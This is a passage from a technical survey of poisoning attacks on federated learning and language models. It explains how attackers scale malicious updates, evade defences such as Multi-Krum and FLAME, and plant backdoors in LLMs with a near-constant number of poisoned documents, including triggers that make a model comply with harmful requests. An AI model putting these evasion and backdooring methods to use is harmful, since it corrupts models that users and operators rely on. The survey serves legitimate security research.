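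The malicious client computed an update that would make the shared model classify an image of a sandal as a sneaker, then multiplied it by ten to cancel the server's division by ten. In general, a client with a share αₘ of the weight multiplies its update by 1/αₘ. After three rounds, the shared model was highly confident that the sandal was a sneaker, and it still became accurate on other images. When the client instead added up to 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal image to its data and sent the resulting update without enlarging it, the attack failed completely.

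Robust rules did not reliably stop the attack either. Krum uses one client's update undiluted, so the attacker needed only to double the malicious part of its update, instead of multiplying it by ten. Krum chose the malicious client in 26 of 40 rounds. Against the median, an attack that did not enlarge the update made the model misclassify the sandal with a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The attacker made up 10% of the clients and took part in every round, which would be rare in a cross-device system.

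### Fixed intervals and random selection

Many early experiments simplified sampling by making one attacker appear at regular intervals. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, compared this fixed-frequency attack with random selection. To match a population ratio ε with n clients per round, they had one attacker appear every 1/(εn) rounds. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, selected 30 of them per round, and tried to make the model classify certain writers' sevens as ones.

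At ε = 3.3%, the fixed-frequency attacker appears in every round, and at 0.33% it appears in every tenth round. Random selection gives a similar result at 0.33%, with at least one attacker in 9.5% of rounds. But at 3.3%, random selection leaves about 36% of rounds with no attacker, 37% with one and 26% with two or more. When several malicious clients were selected in the same round, the researchers had them split one enlarged update between them, so the extra clients added nothing.

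Sun and colleagues found the fixed-frequency attack slightly more effective, and the missed rounds are a likely reason. The two attacks otherwise behaved alike. The backdoor was less effective when fewer than 1% of the clients were malicious. Limiting the norm of each update to 3 stopped the backdoor even with an attacker in every round, and hardly affected the model's other performance. Most honest updates had norms below 2.

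Later studies kept the fixed schedule for convenience. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) justifies it as a way to reduce the variance of the results and make methods easier to compare. On average, attackers appear about as often under either schedule, but a fixed schedule leaves out the long gaps that random selection can produce. With random selection at a population ratio of 0.1% and 50 clients per round, a malicious client takes part about once in 20 rounds, but 8% of the gaps last longer than 50 rounds.

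During such gaps, honest updates can erase a backdoor. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) tested an attack designed to account for other users' later updates to the model. The attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked about 65% of the time after the attack ended, compared with 25% for an attack that didn't account for later updates. However, a fifth of the rounds is a lot, and with 50 clients per round, an attacker would need to control about 0.45% of the population to take part that often.

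Repeated participation can also substitute for more clients. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, re-examined a well-known attack in which four clients each plant one piece of a backdoor's trigger. Earlier work had compared it with one client that used the whole trigger once, and attributed its success to splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues had four clients out of 100 send enlarged updates with the whole trigger, one after another, then trained for 100 rounds with only honest clients. The backdoor's success rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than when one client attacked once. When one client attacked four times, the success rate was within 6.1 points of the rate with four clients.

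In that experiment, 1% of the clients did nearly as much as 4% because they sent the same number of malicious updates. Lian and colleagues therefore propose reporting how many malicious updates reach the server and their total weight, along with the number of malicious clients. Of the fifteen published papers they examined that used the split-trigger attack for comparison, eight did not say whether the server selected the malicious clients at random or the researchers forced them into rounds.

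### Updates that cancel and updates that accumulate

Attacks that aim to ruin a model's overall accuracy also depend on how the malicious updates combine across rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that the malicious updates in earlier attacks often cancelled each other out, because an attack might try to increase a weight in one round and decrease it in the next. For instance, an attacker who always opposes the honest updates has to change direction whenever those updates do.

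The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* measures this with a flipping rate, the fraction of weights that a malicious client pushes in the opposite direction from the previous round. In a test on MNIST, an attack that opposes honest updates had a flipping rate of around 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors. The rate then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

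Two attacks with the same poisoning ratio and step size can move a weight very different distances. Suppose each attack moves the weight by one unit per round for 1,500 rounds. If an attack reverses direction with probability 40% each time, independently of earlier rounds, the weight typically ends up about 47 units from where it started. If the attack never reverses, the weight ends up 1,500 units away, about 32 times as far. In real training, the difference may be smaller because honest updates pull the weight back as it drifts.

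PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, avoids reversals by choosing a random direction for each weight in advance and keeping to it. Any large enough movement in a random direction ruins the model, so the attacker doesn't need to know honest clients' data or updates. The fake clients need only the shared model, which the server sends to every client it selects.

The attacker still has to choose how far to push each weight, because a defence may reject updates that look unusual. PoisonedFL estimates the relative sizes of these pushes from how the shared model changed in the previous round, after subtracting the fake clients' estimated contribution. It sets the total length of the malicious update to a multiple of the length of that change, and the multiple starts at eight.

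The attacker then checks how many weights have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If no malicious updates got through, about half would match by chance. If the number of matches is not significantly higher than that, the attacker concludes that the defence has been rejecting the updates and reduces the multiple by 30%, though never below 0.5.

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The fake clients equalled 20% of the genuine clients, or 16.7% of all 1,440. The server selected 10% of the clients in each round, so an average round had 24 fake clients out of 144. In about 95% of rounds, the fake share was between 11% and 22%. The table shows the percentage of MNIST test images that the final model got wrong. Random guessing would get 90% wrong.

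| Defence | No attack | Strongest of seven earlier attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Norm bound | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% |

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset, and FLAME groups similar updates and filters out suspicious groups. Five of the seven earlier attacks had the advantage of knowing all the genuine clients' updates. Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did clearly more damage than every earlier attack in 32 of 40 cases, and less than the best of them in two. Its weakest result was on a dataset of shopping records, where FLAME held the error to 28%, compared with 12% without an attack.

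These failures occurred even though the fake share stayed well below one half. Xie and colleagues explain that the proofs behind robust rules rest on assumptions that often do not hold in practice. Limiting how far an attacker can move the weights also does not guarantee a small change in the error rate. On the shopping data, Multi-Krum rejected about two thirds of the malicious updates, but the rest pushed in the same direction every round, and the final error was 74%.

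Varying the share of clients per round from 1% to 100% made almost no difference to the results, as the sampling formula would suggest at such a high population ratio. Even if the server picks only 14 of the 1,440 clients, over 90% of rounds contain a fake one. At a population ratio of 0.01%, most rounds would contain none, and honest training would have long periods to undo the damage. Xie and colleagues tested fake-to-genuine ratios down to 1%. On CIFAR-10, a ratio of 5% (4.8% of all clients) was enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

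A server could also detect the fake clients by their consistency, because they never reverse direction as honest clients often do. Xie and colleagues tried a defence that looks for clients with unusually few reversals, and it detected the fake clients accurately. But when the fake clients reversed slightly more than 8% of their weights at random, the defence detected none of them, and the attack still reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. A server can check for reversals only in clients that take part repeatedly, which is unusual in a system with millions of phones.

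Later experiments by Mouri and colleagues were less favourable to PoisonedFL, which did far less damage under Multi-Krum and FLTrust than under plain averaging. Some of these experiments lasted only about 250 rounds, whereas Xie and colleagues trained for at least 6,000. PoisonedFL works by accumulating small shifts, so it may need the longer run. Its success with 16.7% of the clients therefore does not mean that the same percentage would be enough in a short run.

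## Comparing different attacks at the same ratio

Conditions other than the ratio and run length can also decide how strong an attack looks. Lu and colleagues added poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean ones in CIFAR-10, and a small convolutional network lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Bouaziz and colleagues poisoned 1% of every batch on the same dataset, and in three out of four runs a similar network diverged and became useless. Their attacker had a third as much poison but could make new images at every training step, knowing the network's current weights, whereas Lu and colleagues' attacker had to finish all the images before training began.

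### Conditions that papers rarely share

Lu and colleagues complained in 2022 that papers on availability attacks make inconsistent assumptions and so compare attacks unfairly. Some papers assume the attacker knows only the training data. Others assume the attacker also knows the model and the training procedure, and a few add the test data. The eight attacks in their survey used training sets of between 100 and 60,000 images, and larger sets seem harder to poison at the same ratio. The stated ratios went up to 40%, and only one of the eight attacks had neural networks among its targets.

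They then compared five attacks at the same ratio of poisoned to clean images, r = 3%, on the full MNIST dataset. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the accuracy of three kinds of model.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
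| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

TGDA is Lu and colleagues' own attack. It trains a second network to produce poisoned images, accounting for how the victim's weights will respond. Against logistic regression, crude label flipping does more than half as much damage as TGDA, and the improved min-max attack does just as much. Against the convolutional network, however, TGDA does over ten times as much damage as any other attack, and the min-max attack slightly improves the model. Someone who tested only logistic regression could conclude that the choice of attack hardly matters at a 3% poisoning ratio.

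The back-gradient attack also took longer to compute, needing 2,153 hours (about 90 days) to prepare its poison for the convolutional network, compared with 75 hours for TGDA. The back-gradient attack makes its poisoned images one at a time, so an attacker with only a week would have reached a much lower ratio.

For a fair comparison at the same poisoning ratio, the attackers should also know the same things about the model and the data, be able to recompute their poison equally often, and face the same optimiser and aggregation rule. If they can send different kinds of input, such as valid images in one case and arbitrary gradients in the other, everything else has to match so that the comparison measures the effect of that difference.

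Federated learning has even more settings to match. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that papers differed in the number of attackers, the poisoning ratio, the rounds in which poisoning took place and how the server selected clients. They also differed in whether all malicious clients held the same poisoned dataset. Few papers had considered this last setting, but it strongly affected how well backdoors worked and how long they lasted, because it changes the overall share of poisoned samples.

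*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) tests backdoor attacks at ratios of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% under more uniform conditions. Malicious clients are selected at random, as honest clients are, and cannot see honest updates where that would be unrealistic. But attacks can still differ in how much each malicious client scales up its update and in what fraction of its data is poisoned, so two attacks at 5% may poison different shares of the examples.

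### Data and model poisoning on one scale

Researchers have long found model poisoning more harmful than data poisoning, but early comparisons gave model poisoning other advantages. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) gave compromised clients poisoned data made for a centrally trained classifier, whose error rate it had raised from 10% to 16%. With plain averaging, the data raised the error rate by about half, and malicious updates raised it much more. But malicious clients could adapt their updates during training, while the attacker prepared the data only once.

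Bouaziz and colleagues removed this difference. They measure α in gradient generation units, as the attacker's share of each batch, whether the attacker sends images or gradients. Both kinds of attacker can recompute their inputs at every step and know the current weights, the optimiser and the aggregation rule. Neither can see the honest part of the batch, so both estimate its gradients from a separate sample of similar images.

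The data poisoner first works out which gradient a model poisoner would send, then searches for images and labels that produce a gradient close to it. Earlier researchers had used this search, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct a person's private training images from the gradients their device sent. In that case, an image with the right gradient is certain to exist, but a malicious gradient may not correspond to any image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, while the network in the experiment had 1.6 million weights, so the data poisoner cannot produce most conceivable gradients.

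Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the average of the whole batch, so that training runs backwards. The orthogonal attack turns the average at right angles to the honest one, so that training stalls. The third attack is Little is Enough, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019. For each weight, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest gradients and sends

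v = μ − zσ

The number z controls how far the poisoned value lies from the honest mean. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker picks the z that changes the aggregation rule's result the most.

The attack works because honest gradients vary so much. Suppose the honest gradients for one weight follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 1. With z = 1, the attacker sends −0.995, which doesn't stand out because about a sixth of the honest gradients are at least as low. Under plain averaging, the poison lowers the mean by αzσ. At α = 1%, this is 0.01, which moves the mean from 0.005 to −0.005, so the weight changes at the normal speed in the wrong direction.

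With plain averaging, all three kinds of model poisoning held accuracy at about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, at every ratio from 1% to 48%. The result was the same for both optimisers tested, SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam, which scales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The reported figure was the best accuracy at any point in training, so these networks never learned anything useful.

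Data poisoning was less reliable. With SGD and 1% poisoned images, the images that imitated Little is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, even though every image was valid and had a valid label. The images that imitated the other two attacks slowed training slightly at most.

With Adam, none of the three attacks ruined the network. The table shows the network's best accuracy and, in brackets, the epoch (pass through the training data) in which it reached that accuracy.

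| Poisoned images (α) | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's scaling keeps training from diverging as abruptly as it does with SGD. Adam still did not stop model poisoning. At α = 1%, Little is Enough held the network to 10.2% accuracy when the attacker sent gradients, compared with 66.3% when the attacker sent images. With SGD, the same 1% of images was usually enough to destroy the model. The advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning at the same ratio therefore depends heavily on the optimiser.

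The type of network also mattered. On a small vision transformer trained with Adam, data poisoning based on gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack could make the model useless at high enough ratios. Little is Enough, which did best against the convolutional network with SGD, only slowed training.

### Multi-Krum and narrower feasible sets

Bouaziz and colleagues repeated the experiment with SGD and Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients that lie closest to their neighbours. They set Multi-Krum to tolerate 10% malicious inputs. The table gives the best accuracy under model poisoning.

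| Malicious gradients (α) | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 63.2% | 65.3% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 65.9% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

At a poisoning ratio of 20%, the attacker exceeds Multi-Krum's limit and every attack succeeds. Below the limit, the Little is Enough attack still does severe damage, while the other two attacks mostly fail. Data poisoning that imitated Little is Enough also evaded Multi-Krum at 5% and drastically reduced accuracy.

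The researchers found that at α = 5%, Multi-Krum kept 91% of the gradients from poisoned images that imitated Little is Enough, but only 0.02% of those from images that imitated gradient ascent. With this setting, Multi-Krum keeps roughly 90% of all inputs, so the Little is Enough images passed the filter about as often as honest inputs and still made up about 5% of what the server averaged. For gradient ascent, the poisoned share after filtering was about 0.001%, several thousand times smaller, although both attacks started at the same ratio.

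Multi-Krum also kept 92% of the Little is Enough images at α = 1%, but Bouaziz and colleagues caution that a high selection rate does not necessarily mean a successful attack. A poisoned gradient has to stay close to the honest ones to get past the filter, which limits how much harm each input can do.

Using SGD and plain averaging, they also varied the feasible set, the range of images the attacker could use. In the loosest version, pixels could take any value. In the next, they had to be whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in a real image file. In the strictest, each poisoned image also had to be almost identical to a real one. The Little is Enough attack became less effective with each restriction, although the ratio and the attacker's knowledge stayed the same. A study that allows impossible pixel values may therefore report a lower ratio for the same damage than one that requires images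 a person would accept.

### Write access and the flipping budget

An attacker who can only change labels has an even narrower feasible set. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied this attacker in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, and split the poisoning ratio in two:

ρ = k · b

Here k is the fraction of examples whose labels the attacker could change (the attacker's write access), b is the fraction of those labels that the attacker may flip (the flipping budget), and ρ is the largest fraction of all labels that can be false.

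Two attackers with ρ = 5% can differ greatly in how much choice they have over which labels to flip. In a batch of 1,000 messages sent to the spam filter, an attacker with k = 0.05 and b = 1 can access 50 messages and flip all their labels. An attacker with k = 0.5 and b = 0.1 can access 500 messages and flip the labels on any 50 of them.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker chooses which flips to make by scoring each possible one. The score measures how much the flip would turn the poisoned gradient away from the average gradient of the clean batch, which training would normally follow. The attacker then makes the flips with the highest positive scores until the budget runs out. For logistic regression with plain averaging, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other selection within the budget does better in a single step.

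If the scores of the 1,000 messages were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker with 50 messages would average about 0.5 per flip. The attacker with 500 messages could flip only the highest-scoring tenth and average about 0.95, nearly twice as much. If the 500 messages include the other attacker's 50, wider access can't be a disadvantage in that step, because the attacker could choose the same 50 flips. This isn't guaranteed over a whole training run, because the best flips in one step may not lead to the worst final model.

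The experimental results were mostly consistent with this reasoning. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, widening access at a fixed ρ often did more damage than raising the budget. With narrow access, a larger budget made little difference. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, selected flips did more damage than random ones at the same k and b. Like the attackers in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, this attacker knew the model's current weights and could choose again each round. It also saw the honest gradients, which those attackers had to estimate.

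Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared an attacker who controls all the data on a fraction δ of the clients with one who controls a fraction δ of the data on every client. For the best possible learning method, and leaving out constants common to both, the worst-case errors are of the order

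δζ²  if the poison is concentrated on a few clients

δσ²  if it is spread over all clients

ζ² measures how much the average gradients of different clients vary, and σ² measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary within a client. If ζ² is four times σ², concentrating the poison raises the error bound fourfold.

The two results are compatible because the attacker has a different advantage in each. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments, all clients drew on the same kind of data, so a malicious client could not pass for an unusual honest one, but wide access gave the attacker a better choice of labels. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' work, the spread-out attacker has no larger pool to choose from than the concentrated attacker, who gains when clients differ. An attacker with access to half the phones in a federation could have both advantages at ρ = 5%.

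El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also compared their label flips with Little is Enough when the server used the median or the trimmed mean. For small neural networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the flips did nearly as much damage at the same percentage. But the percentage was the share of labels flipped in their attack and the share of clients controlled in Little is Enough. At 5%, the Little is Enough attacker controlled 5 of 100 clients, which held 80 of the 1,600 examples in a batch. The label flipper at 5% would change 80 labels in such a batch, but with b = 0.1 could choose them from 800 examples.

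Attacks at the same ratio can also differ in how the poisoned examples are spread over clients. If 80 false labels fell at random among 100 clients with 16 examples each, about 56 clients would have at least one. The median's guarantee holds only when a minority of clients are malicious, so it would not apply, even though most of those 56 clients would send nearly honest updates.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also used a different version of Little is Enough. They fixed z at 3 and always pushed against the sign of the honest mean, while Bouaziz and colleagues adjusted z to the aggregation rule. A fixed z may not give the strongest model poisoning attack against the median. The experiment shows that label flips can rival one particular gradient attack, but a better-tuned gradient attack might still do much more damage at 5%.

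### When data can imitate any gradient

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that data poisoning can achieve the same result as model poisoning in personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model and all users share a global one. Training minimises the sum of all the users' losses plus a penalty on the distance between each local model and the global model.

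The theorem requires each user's loss to be convex and the learning rate to be constant. The penalty must grow without limit as the models move apart, as the distance and the squared distance do. Each user must also be able to bring their local model as close as they like to the one they prefer by supplying enough honest data, whatever data others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

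The theorem states that, for any target model, one malicious user can steer the shared model to that target by sending gradients that converge if and only if the same user can bring the shared model arbitrarily close to that target with a poisoned dataset.

The proof replaces the gradients with a local model and then replaces that model with data. For example, suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models keep one weight at 0, and a malicious user wants this weight to be 1 in the shared model. With a squared-distance penalty, the shared weight is the average of the eleven local weights, so a malicious local weight of 11 brings it to 1. The malicious user then labels many examples as a model with that weight would, until training on them produces a local weight close to 11.

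The theorem compares attackers with the same share of users, but the data poisoner may need a much larger share of the examples. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that one poisoned example is enough, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users N, and its label in proportion to N². A simple check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead send about N² examples of ordinary size. With 1,000 users who have 100 examples each, that is about a million poisoned examples against 100,000 honest ones, ignoring constant factors. The attacker is then 0.1% of the users but supplies 91% of the data. The theorem therefore does not mean that 1% of poisoned examples can do what 1% of malicious gradients can. The theorem also no longer applies if the server limits how many examples a user may supply.

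In practice, an attack can need less data. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each. A malicious user with 2,000 images made the shared model label every digit as the next one, with nines becoming zeros. The researchers report the poisoned share as 3.3% of the 60,000 honest images, which is 3.2% of all the images. The attacker was one of eleven users, or 9.1% of them. The poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an equally effective attack with normal values needed many more images.

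When the penalty was the distance rather than the squared distance, the tested gradient attack failed because this penalty limits how strongly any user can influence the shared model. The theorem also covers this case, so if no permitted gradient attack can reach a target, no poisoned dataset can come arbitrarily close to it.

The theorem generally does not cover deep neural networks. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, for instance if they have the same neurons in a different order, so extra data does not determine a single best set of weights. The theorem still applies when only the last layer is trained. According to Boudou and colleagues, the proof covers only plain averaging, not robust aggregation rules.

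For robust aggregation rules, whether model poisoning does more harm than data poisoning depends on how harm is measured. In the 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, when the same fraction of clients is malicious, a suitable method based on the trimmed mean limits the error from model poisoning to the same order of magnitude as the unavoidable error from data poisoning. Their result concerns how well training minimises the honest clients' loss. Boudou and colleagues instead studied generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. In a numerical test with 15 clients, of which one to seven were malicious, model poisoning always caused a larger generalisation error than the worst possible data poisoning, even when less than a third of the clients were malicious, a case their proof does not cover.

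The proposed explanation is that both attacks can mislead the server equally about which direction reduces the loss, but model poisoning does more harm to generalisation because it can make the final model depend more on individual examples.

### One ratio, a threshold or a whole curve

Once all these conditions are matched, the simplest way to report the result is to give the damage at one fixed ratio, as Lu and colleagues did at 3%. This makes results easy to compare across models, but the choice of ratio can determine how the attacks rank. In the Multi-Krum experiment, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack are almost equally harmless at 5%. At 10%, gradient ascent cuts accuracy to 34% while the orthogonal attack has no effect, and at 20% both reduce the network to guessing. Under plain averaging, a fixed ratio gives no ranking because every kind of model poisoning reduces accuracy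 to chance at the lowest ratio tested.

A study can also report the lowest ratio that causes a given amount of damage. This suits an operator who wants to know how small an attacker to worry about, but the answer depends on how much damage the study chooses as its threshold. For each of two accuracy limits, the table shows the lowest tested ratio at which model poisoning kept accuracy below that limit in the Multi-Krum experiment.

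| Attack | Below 50% accuracy | Below 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Little is Enough | 1% | 5% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 20% |
| Orthogonal | 20% | 20% |

Gradient ascent needs half the poisoning ratio of the orthogonal attack by the 50% standard, but the same ratio by the 20% standard. There were no tests between 10% and 20%, so the true thresholds in the last column could still differ.

A threshold also tends to describe the attacker's best case. Bouaziz and colleagues say in summary that data poisoning can reduce a network to chance with "as low as 1%" of poisoned points. That figure comes from one of their three attacks, with SGD and plain averaging, and in one run in four the network did not fall to chance. They tried no ratio below 1%, so less poison might have been enough. With Adam, their data poisoning never reduced the convolutional network to chance.

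Reporting accuracy at every tested ratio avoids these problems and shows whether the ranking of two attacks changes with the ratio. With Adam, the orthogonal images did the most damage at 5%, and the gradient ascent images did the most at 20%. The differences are only about one percentage point and come from four runs each, so the order could be due to chance. Full curves also require a lot of computation. Bouaziz and colleagues' results for model poisoning cover three attacks, three combinations of optimiser and aggregation rule, and seven ratios, with four runs of each, for a total of 252 training runs. TGDA took 162 hours on eight graphics processors for a larger network at a single ratio, so seven ratios would take about 47 days.

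Even a full curve depends on how the study measures damage. An operator can get the best accuracy reached during training by regularly checking the model on clean data and keeping the best version. Bouaziz and colleagues found that this form of early stopping limited the damage from poisoned images. An operator who keeps the final model may do much worse. Best accuracy also doesn't show how much the attack slows training. With Adam and 20% of images imitating gradient ascent, the network lost only six percentage points of accuracy but needed 34 epochs instead of four to reach its best result. For a company that pays for every hour of training, the delay could be the more serious harm.

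For the label flipper, plotting accuracy against ρ alone would group together attackers with very different access. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi therefore also plotted accuracy as a heat map, with write access on one axis and the flipping budget on the other.

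## Fraction or absolute number

An experiment must vary the size of the training set to show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. For the daily spam filter, 1% of one day's mail is 100 messages, and 1% of ten years' mail is 365,000. Collecting more mail therefore makes an attack harder if the attacker needs 1% of the mail, but not if 100 messages are enough.

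### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues instead set the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount with three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

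The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and the researchers scattered these documents at random through the corpus. They measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

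| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attack had needed the same share of tokens at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

The experiment rules out a fixed percentage, but it doesn't show that the number of poisoned documents needed is exactly constant. The threshold is between 100 and 250, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grew 22-fold. Growth in proportion to the fourth root of the data, for example, would fit. The training curves are better evidence for a constant, because with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of them.

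Two opposite effects may also be cancelling out, because larger models see more clean text but need fewer examples to learn. The runs with half and twice the usual data separate these effects by keeping model size fixed, but they cover only the two smaller models and a fourfold range of data.

### How the poison is mixed in

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute, resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. The trigger here was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning ratio from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. When they plotted attack success against the number of poisoned examples seen so far, the curves for different ratios nearly coincided.

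They also varied the density of poison within a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Frequency made little difference, but at higher densities the attack needed more poisoned examples. The researchers suspect that the attack needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 512 poisoned ones fit into a single batch at 50% density but take five batches at 10%. If this explanation is right, the poison count works as a measure mainly because real poison would be so sparse that each example would fall in a different batch.

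When the researchers then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every mixture had first reached almost 100% success. They found no simple rule for which mixtures make the backdoor last longest.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, allows a much wider range of ratios. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

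A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results implies that the number of poisoned examples required rises slightly, with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. For 80% success, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by about 17%. They warn that other formulas could fit almost as well.

The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A poison count, like a ratio, therefore measures an attacker's capability only for a given training procedure.

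The order of the data also mattered. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. When all the poison came at the start, later clean examples mostly removed the backdoor. When it came at the end, 100 poisoned examples worked at a constant learning rate, but the attack failed when the rate fell towards zero. The near-constant count applies to poison mixed evenly through the data.

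### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

A likely reason is that no clean example contradicts a rare trigger. In the daily spam filter, for example, honest mail never changes the weight of an invented word. With a step size of 0.5 and mini-batches of 100, each planted message labelled as legitimate lowers that weight by at most 0.005. A thousand of them can therefore lower it by up to 5, enough to reduce a spam probability from 95% to 11%. This is true whether the filter has trained on a hundred thousand other messages or a hundred million.

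But a rare trigger alone isn't enough to make the count decisive. Suppose the operator instead looks for the weights that minimise the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)w² on each weight w. The p planted messages out of N then pull on the invented word's weight with a strength of at most p/N, while the penalty pulls it back towards zero with a strength of λ|w|. At the minimum these balance, so

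|w| ≤ p / (λN)

For λ = 0.001 and 1,000 planted messages, the limit is 100 if N is 10,000, but only 0.1 if N is 10 million. The fraction of planted messages determines the outcome here, even though no clean message contains the word.

Language models fit neither calculation exactly, because the same weights process many kinds of text. Experiments have tested whether the amount of clean data matters, but the role of the trigger's rarity is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by holding the poison count fixed and increasing the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not vary that number.

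In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) propose a different explanation, based on how networks learn features. They analyse a single neuron that learns from data in which the attacker has shifted some inputs by a trigger of adjustable strength. If the neuron's features are fixed in advance, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as the poisoning ratio to the power −1/2. If the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the exponent is only −1/4. With a fixed number of poisoned examples and 20 times as much clean data, the trigger would have to be 4.5 times as strong in the first case and 2.1 times in the second. Experiments on small image datasets confirmed that feature learning reduces the strength required. The theory makes it plausible that dilution matters little in large networks, but it still predicts some effect. Souly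 and colleagues used the same trigger at every size and saw hardly any effect.

### Attacks that clean data resists

An availability attack has to change how a model handles ordinary inputs, so every clean example of those inputs weakens it. If an attacker labels 100 invoices as spam and the training set contains 1,000 legitimate ones, 9% of the invoices have a false label. With 100,000 legitimate invoices, the share is 0.1%. The shift in a plain average shrinks in the same way because it is proportional to the poisoning ratio.

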